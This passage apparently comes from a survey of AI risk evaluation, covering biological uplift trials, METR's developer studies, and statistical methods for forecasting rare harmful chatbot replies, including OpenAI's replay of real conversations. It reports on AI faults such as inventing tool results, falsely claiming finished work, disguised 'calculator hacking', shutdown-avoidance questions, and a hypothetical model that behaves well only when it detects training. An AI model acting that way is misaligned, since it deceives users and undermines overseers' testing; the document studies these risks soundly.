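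The researchers concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with, but acknowledged that they had not measured how far beyond. The scores alone could not support so firm a conclusion, because the comparison group had only four teams. The researchers also had chat logs and interviews, in which several teams complained that the chatbot refused questions or only repeated what was online.

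OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 students and 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored its accuracy out of 10. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The experts' version of GPT-4, unlike the students', did not refuse dangerous questions, which may partly explain their larger gain.

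OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it was not statistically significant. That finding depended on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants could give as many as 50 comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

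Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the correction is meant for studies that search many comparisons for any significant result, while this study had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He was right, and choosing a primary endpoint in advance would have avoided the dispute. OpenAI itself pointed out that missing a real danger may do much more harm than a false alarm, which is another reason for a less strict threshold.

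Another of Marcus's arguments is weaker. On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and he read this as a possible fourfold increase. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about 17% of the time. He also chose this task after seeing the results.

Both trials were soon out of date because they tested models from 2023. In June 2025, less than 17 months after OpenAI published its results, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk level for biological weapons. OpenAI said it considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples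 that models could already guide motivated users towards such weapons. None of this shows that the 2024 measurements were wrong for the models tested.

### Four people against five

Both 2024 trials tested planning and written answers, which are only part of the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. Using harmless materials, the participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and how to use language models.

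The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Risk ratio |
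|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by experts and people with strong forecasting records | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |

The success rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it therefore represent four people and five people. Two more successes with AI would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. For example, true success rates of about 3.3% without AI and 8.6% with it would give a ratio of 2.62 and still fit the data. The same counts give an interval for the risk difference of about −10 to +7 percentage points.

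The researchers planned for 90% power, but that assumed far more people would succeed. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so 13 in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, only about ten would have been expected to succeed, and the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

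The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly on the easiest core task, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. That result deserves some caution because the researchers didn't correct for testing several outcomes. However, dropout probably didn't cause the difference, since 64 people in each group met the attendance requirement.

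After seeing that the trial had too little power, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The interval for the primary endpoint has the same upper limit by coincidence.

Small uplifts can compound when someone must complete several tasks. If three tasks were independent and AI multiplied success on each by 1.42, it would multiply success on all three by about 2.9. An effect that large is unlikely given the observed counts, and the Bayesian model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32 (0.69–2.35).

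The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the step. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. But they suggest that AI helped people get started and make progress even when they didn't finish.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants using the models came to think the models helped less, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. In the AI group, those who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models.

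The trial also left out some obstacles that beginners would face in practice, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks. Overall, it is reasonable evidence against a very large uplift for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it does little to rule out a doubling.

### A larger effect on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger uplift. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The abstract describes the participants with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the risk ratio is about 3.5.

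| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices, 47 of them with technical backgrounds and programming experience |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Mostly the same generation |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Written answers and computing tasks |
| Risk ratio | 1.42 per task (0.74–2.62) | About 3.5 (2.4–5.3) |

The last range is the interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, converted using a 5% success rate without AI. The two ranges overlap slightly, so chance could explain some of the difference, though probably not most of it.

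The choice of models can't explain much of the difference in results, since both trials included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Differences between the participants may explain more. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience of testing language models or writing prompts for them, and ten alternated between working with and without AI instead of staying in one randomly assigned group. But the most likely explanation is that the trials measured different things. A participant can copy a model's answer to a written question, and on most of the benchmarks the best model working alone scored higher than the people using it. In a laboratory, participants still have to carry out correct instructions by hand, and a beginner may not notice when something has gone wrong.

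One of the computing tasks shows that the comparison group's resources matter too. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper most relevant to the task, and the AI advantage disappeared, with average scores of 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. They suggest that AI would have helped mainly by finding that paper. They also accidentally omitted part of this task's instructions, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

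Nobody has yet given the same people both written and laboratory tasks with the same models, which would test the explanation directly. Until someone does, a large uplift on written answers should count as evidence about the planning stage of an attack and a small uplift in the laboratory as evidence about a later stage, so an average of the two would not describe either stage.

### Developers who would not work without AI

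*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports METR's trial of AI tools on real programming work, using models available between February and June 2025. The trial covered sixteen developers, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), and 246 tasks, according to Domenic, a participating developer. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

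METR started a second trial in August 2025, testing newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) announced in February that it was redesigning the study because the results were unreliable.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

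More developers were now refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to 70 of them and halves the time for the other 30, so it saves 15% overall. If the developer keeps 20 of those 30 out of the trial, the saving on the remaining 80 tasks is only about 6%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the 80 tasks in the trial, but it cannot correct for the missing 20. METR's data probably include too few of the tasks where AI helps most, whereas early outbreak data include too many severe cases.

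After METR assigned the tasks, some developers were less likely to finish those they had been told to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would also hide some of AI's benefit. The time records became harder to trust as developers began working on other things while an AI agent ran.

METR concluded that AI probably saved more time than its estimates showed, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much. This conclusion is sensible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates of their own speed-up were quite unreliable, so AI may have saved less time than they expected on some of the tasks they held back.

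Each redesign has drawbacks. METR could assign fixed tasks so that developers couldn't choose which to submit, but these would be less like their normal work. It could require each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but this would deter more people from taking part and reduce the trial's power. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the conditions.

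Hong and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their participants were beginners, few of whom had come to depend on AI for laboratory work. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI tools against the rules, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. As more students learn science with a chatbot, researchers may find it harder to recruit a comparison group that can do without AI for future biology trials.

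### Results that arrive after the next model

A common objection to uplift trials is that developers have replaced the models by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work on 22 August 2025 and published on 18 February 2026, 180 days later. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated for software tasks, time horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold in that period, though AI abilities in biology may not have advanced at the same rate.

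The objection is strongest against null results, because the next model may give a lot of uplift even if a trial found that the current one gives little. A finding of large uplift stays useful for longer, since later models are usually at least as capable. A company relying on a null result from an old model therefore needs new evidence. After finding a large uplift, a company needs a good reason to think the danger has fallen, such as safeguards that the trial did not include.

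Trials can also show how to interpret cheaper tests that developers can run on every new model. On one virology benchmark, the leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but before the Hong trial it was hard to know what such a score meant for a beginner. That laboratory trial suggests that models of about that standard helped beginners only modestly, so taking the benchmark at face value would have overstated the uplift.

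One trial is not enough to calibrate a test, though. If models that score 60% on a benchmark give a risk ratio of 1.4 in a trial, we still don't know what ratio to expect at 80%. The effect could grow gradually or jump once models stop making the mistakes that cause beginners to fail. Finding out would take at least one more trial, preferably several, with stronger models and the same tasks. The test itself must also be accurate. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader for laboratory instructions written by language models, but said that its accuracy needed more rigorous study before they could judge how well it worked.

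The cost of trials limits how often anyone can repeat them. OpenAI found that most of the expense of its 2024 study came from security and from the number of participants and hours it needed. Recording intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, could make later trials cheaper, because far more people reach the early steps than finish, and differences are easier to detect when successes are common. But progress through these steps may not mean that more people finish, because a model might help with every step except the one that stops most people.

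A repeated trial could also include a third group using the older models. If the trial tested only the newest models, a higher success rate than in 2025 might mean that the models had improved or that people had become better at using them. With both generations in the same trial, the difference between the two AI groups would come from the models.

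## Predicting rare model behaviour from small samples

Safety tests of a chatbot usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular chatbot answers billions. Suppose that one reply in a million is dangerous. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in a million queries is

1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

If a model gives a dangerous reply to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of finding one, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general consequence of scale, with events that developers never saw likely to become prominent after release. Ruling out a rate this low by the rule of three would take millions of harmless replies, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate it from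 much smaller tests.

### Counting near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal nearly every time and a harmful answer once in a while. A test that records one reply per query shows only whether that reply was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this randomness to get more information from each query. It defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour being studied. A query that draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts has a p of 0.0001, and a test with one reply per query would almost certainly record it as safe.

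If a behaviour occurs on average once in a million queries, every query might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, or one query in a million might produce it every time. Real queries usually lie between these extremes, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest probability of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues therefore try to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

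They first convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small values. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −2.22 when p is one in 10,000, and 0.37 when p is one half. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the maxima of many different distributions settle into one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. At high scores, the logarithm of S then falls along a straight line:

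ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend it. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−ln n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The paper prints this last line with the sign of b reversed.) Undoing the conversion gives the forecast probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

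Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest query has a p of one in a million, and the highest has a p of one in 10,000. The shares of queries at those two points are 10/1,000 and 1/1,000, so the line has a slope of −5.68 and an intercept b of −19.5. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.5, so Q(n) is −1.41 and the forecast p is 1.7%.

| Queries | p of the worst query |
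|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

If p in the table is written as 10^(−x), every tenfold increase in queries multiplies x by two thirds, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 and so on. The forecast can show that some query will probably become dangerous at scale even if no reply in the test was harmful.

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries with the highest p. If the highest p in the test were about three times larger and the line ran through the new point, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6.4%. If it were about a third as large, the forecast would be 0.3%. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of any one of them, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

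Many queries can carry a high combined risk even when the worst of them carries little. If each of 100,000 queries had a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, no single query would look dangerous, yet the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and found that it could be high in their data even when the risk from every individual query was low.

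### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each, a model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit the answer. Jones and colleagues split these into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, used the test sets to forecast the highest p in the deployment sets, and compared the forecast with the actual value. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions.

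Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes tested, including forecasts from as few as 100 queries, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in percentage points, but they would be serious for a developer who needs to know whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion.

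The researchers compared their method with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones. The log-normal forecasts were off by a factor of about 250 on average. They underestimated the highest p in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Even a perfectly known Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because at least one of n new queries exceeds it with probability 1 − e^(−1). The straight-line forecasts therefore tend to be too high, which is usually the safer direction. Jones and colleagues instead take 50% as the mark of an unbiased method. In another experiment the overestimate grew as forecasts extended to more queries, so a forecast for billions of queries might be much too high.

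The methods differed most in accuracy when forecasting how many queries have a p above some threshold that no test query reached. The straight-line forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the log-normal ones by a factor of at least 2,000.

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it. A developer can calculate that probability directly from the model without generating replies, which made it practical to check forecasts on so many queries. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other sentences. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 replies to each query and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than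 the worst in the test. When the highest p rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecasts predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

The method also did fairly well when nobody was trying to misuse the model. The researchers wrote roughly 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those a business might give a chatbot, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. On questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the log-normal fit, so the advantage was smaller where a forecast was most needed. Answers to multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence of what a model would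 do with real tools. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) has since applied the forecasts to AI agents, and trains the agents so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst case.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because measuring how often a query produces harmful replies takes many samples. To measure a rate of one in 10,000 to within about 20%, a developer needs to see 96 harmful replies, which takes roughly 960,000 replies to a single query. Importance sampling can reduce that number by drawing samples from a different source, in which the rare event is common, and then correcting the estimate for the difference.

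Wu and Hilton (2024) described the general problem earlier in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, calling it low probability estimation. They tried to estimate how often random inputs would make small models choose one particular token, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one example from plain sampling. They obtained the true rates by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. The best methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then weighted the results to match the original input distribution.

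Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the idea to whole replies. They keep the query fixed and create a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it refuses less often. They sample replies from the altered model, and a second model acts as judge and marks each reply as harmful or not. Each harmful reply then receives a weight:

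weight = probability of the reply under the original model / probability of the reply under the altered model

The estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies sampled. Harmless replies add nothing.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives it once in five. Each harmful reply from the altered model then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 replies from the original model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

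Angell and colleagues tested this method on 313 harmful requests and five openly available models. Its estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and the reduction in replies was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

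The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary replies per query, so a query with a true rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one harmful reply, too few for a precise check. The comparison also left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no harmful replies. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which an experiment of this size could not confirm.

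### When the weights fail

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. If it never produces some kind of harmful reply, reweighting the sample cannot account for those replies. Even if it can produce them, they may be so rare that a small sample nearly always misses them.

Suppose the original model gives harmful reply A once in 10,000 times and harmful reply B nine times in 10,000, so its true rate of harmful replies is 0.1%. The altered model gives A 20% of the time but B only once in 100,000 times. In 99.5% of samples of 500 replies, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. In nearly all the remaining samples, B appears once, with a weight of 90, and the estimate is about 18%. The average over many repetitions is correct, but hardly any single estimate is close.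 A developer who ran the test a few times would probably get the same low figure each time and be reassured by the agreement.

Altering the model more strongly produces more harmful replies, but those replies resemble the original model's less, so the weights vary more and the estimate can get worse. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models' word choices, or by letting the altered model begin a reply and the original finish it. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the strength of the alteration and the blend. Blending keeps every reply possible, but some may still be too unlikely to appear in 500 attempts.

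Wu and Hilton describe a hypothetical model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the behaviour. It fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and estimates how often they would reach the range that produces the output. The method beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling in their tests, which covered only single-token outputs from models with one to four layers.

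Importance sampling and activation extrapolation, as these researchers used them, both require access to the model's internals. The developer of a commercial chatbot has this access, but outside testers usually don't.

### The shape of the tail

A forecast from a small test assumes that the pattern among its most dangerous queries continues far beyond them. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because the ten highest scores from 1,000 test queries cover only one factor of ten, from one query in 100 to one in 1,000, and a forecast for a billion queries extends the line over six more factors of ten. The forecasts also had no error bars. The researchers leave those to future work, along with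 checking whether another of the three extreme-value shapes fits better.

As the number of queries grows, a new cause of failure could become the main one. Suppose a model behaves badly whenever a query contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one query in 10 million. The ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary queries contain no information about this failure, so a line that fits them well would be falsely reassuring. Wu and Hilton raise the more troubling possibility of a model that checks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only then. They suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might receive after release, but nobody has shown that this works for a large model.

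### The grader's errors

Estimating rare events also requires a very accurate grader. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Harmful when giving its single most likely reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
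| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures suggest that a refusal on the first attempt is weak evidence of how the model will respond on the ten-thousandth. But if the judge wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo makes an error rate that high unlikely, at least for replies like Olmo's. Even if all of Olmo's failures were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge's error rate would be about one in 50,000. The judge may still make more mistakes on other models' replies, and Angell and colleagues list its fallibility among their method's limitations.

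False positives caused the same difficulty in the Santa Clara antibody survey, but the rates being estimated here are far lower, so the grader must produce far fewer false positives. They would also distort a forecast based on near misses, because the ten highest scores might belong to queries that the grader misjudges. Missed harms bias the estimates downwards, and a capable model might produce harmful replies that the grader does not recognise.

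### Changing the queries

All the forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same population as those in the test. Jones and colleagues increased the number of queries but did not study what happens when the kind of query changes. Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. They had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite.

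Choosing the worst of 25 rewrites guarantees some increase, and the figure for the original request is too low to check. Ordinary sampling still supports the general finding. When this model replied 100 times to each query, it gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites.

The researchers also used estimates from 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were reliable. This was probably an easy test, because they appear to have divided the rewrites at random, in which case nearly every request had rewrites in both groups. Predicting the response to new requests would be harder.

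In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of prompts. Their method needs only a model's replies. They studied extreme repetition and runaway replies of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power. A small separate model, the surrogate, supplies the vocabulary and a recipe for turning random numbers into short prompts, so anyone using the same recipe draws prompts from the same population.

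To reach rare events, the method proceeds in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of replies in the first stage had at least 878 tokens. The researchers then generated variations on the prompts behind those replies, keeping only variations that also passed 878 tokens, and a tenth of the new set reached 1,719. A tenth of the next set reached 8,118, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives

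0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.03%

This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would have produced about one such reply. Eshra and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling in four settings, and the averages of five runs agreed with the plain-sampling results in all four. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

The same model could have very different rates with different surrogates.

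| Model and behaviour | First surrogate | Second surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B, runaway replies | 54.5% (the model itself) | 0.9% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, runaway replies | 30.5% (the model itself) | 1.8% (Qwen3-0.6B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, repetition | 5.0% (Qwen3-0.6B) | 0.09% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

In the first and last rows, the rates differ by factors of nearly 60, although the models and definitions of failure did not change. Neither surrogate gave consistently higher rates, so no simple correction could convert one surrogate's rates into the other's. Rates from a single surrogate can still be compared between models, but the differences may not be due to the models alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced runaway replies to 1.3% of prompts, about 40 times the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude, which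 may explain part of the difference.

Eshra and colleagues warn that none of these percentages estimates how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, because the prompts were not sampled from real use. A developer can get a better estimate by drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This works best while people keep asking the same kinds of questions. Attackers change their queries when one approach fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model, so even a representative sample of past queries may not include the ones that later cause problems.

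## Replaying real conversations and checking the forecast after release

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can take its test queries from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, forecast how often it would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the rates they measured after its release. Antibody surveys gave epidemiologists a similar check on early fatality ratios, but few estimates of AI hazards have been compared with later measurements.

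### How a replay works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the list of faults and the graders, which are language models with written instructions for marking replies. The share of replayed replies that show a fault is the forecast.
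5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

In each replay, the new model writes only one reply. The earlier turns still contain the old model's words, and no user reacts to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 faults, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding tool and people who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, so the fault rates describe only the remaining traffic.

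### Forecasts and measured rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and measured rates of 20 faults in each of three releases after GPT-5, for a total of 60 forecasts. The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcome, and reconstructed the others afterwards. Across all 60, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

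A high correlation is easy to get here because some faults are more than a hundred times as common as others and their ranking changes little between models. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Checking the forecasts for individual faults is more informative.

| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
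|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The rate of misstated tool results tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the measured rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Compared with GPT-5.2's rate, the forecast implied that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

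Replay predicted the direction of changes in fault rates more reliably than OpenAI's existing tests. Those tests use "Challenging Prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and cover nine of the faults, all types of banned content. In 13 cases, the measured rate of one of these faults changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

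Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties. No model produced extremist content on those prompts, so they couldn't be used to predict whether that fault would become more or less common in any of the three releases. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the Challenging Prompts seven. With the smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Replay was probably the better guide to direction, but 13 cases, three of them about the same fault, are too few to tell how much better.

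### Replay against "no change"

Williams and colleagues had also predicted that replay would beat the assumption that every rate stays where it was with the previous model. It did not. They scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by how surprising it made the measured count. If the forecast is p and the measured rate is q, the penalty is

penalty = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66).

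This penalty depends mostly on common faults. Replay gained a lot on misstated tool results but lost a lot on untrue facts and calculator hacking. It would have come out ahead if untrue facts had been left out. A forecast for extremist content that was ten times too low would hardly have changed the result, so the test is poor evidence of how well replay forecasts the rarest faults.

Replay's forecast was closer to the outcome than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison is biased toward replay, because the old rate is certain to be wrong by at least that factor for the 11 faults selected. Before release, a developer can know which forecasts differ from the old rates, but not which rates will change. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5,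 and only four of those were closer to the outcome than the old rate was.

Part of the problem is a fairly constant bias in the replays. A developer can remove some of this bias by also replaying the conversations with the old model and comparing the two replays. Williams and colleagues did this when they predicted the direction of change, which may be why those predictions did better than their predictions of rates.

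The GPT-5.4 forecasts also changed after the model's release. The researchers registered their first set publicly on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods.

| Forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
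|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

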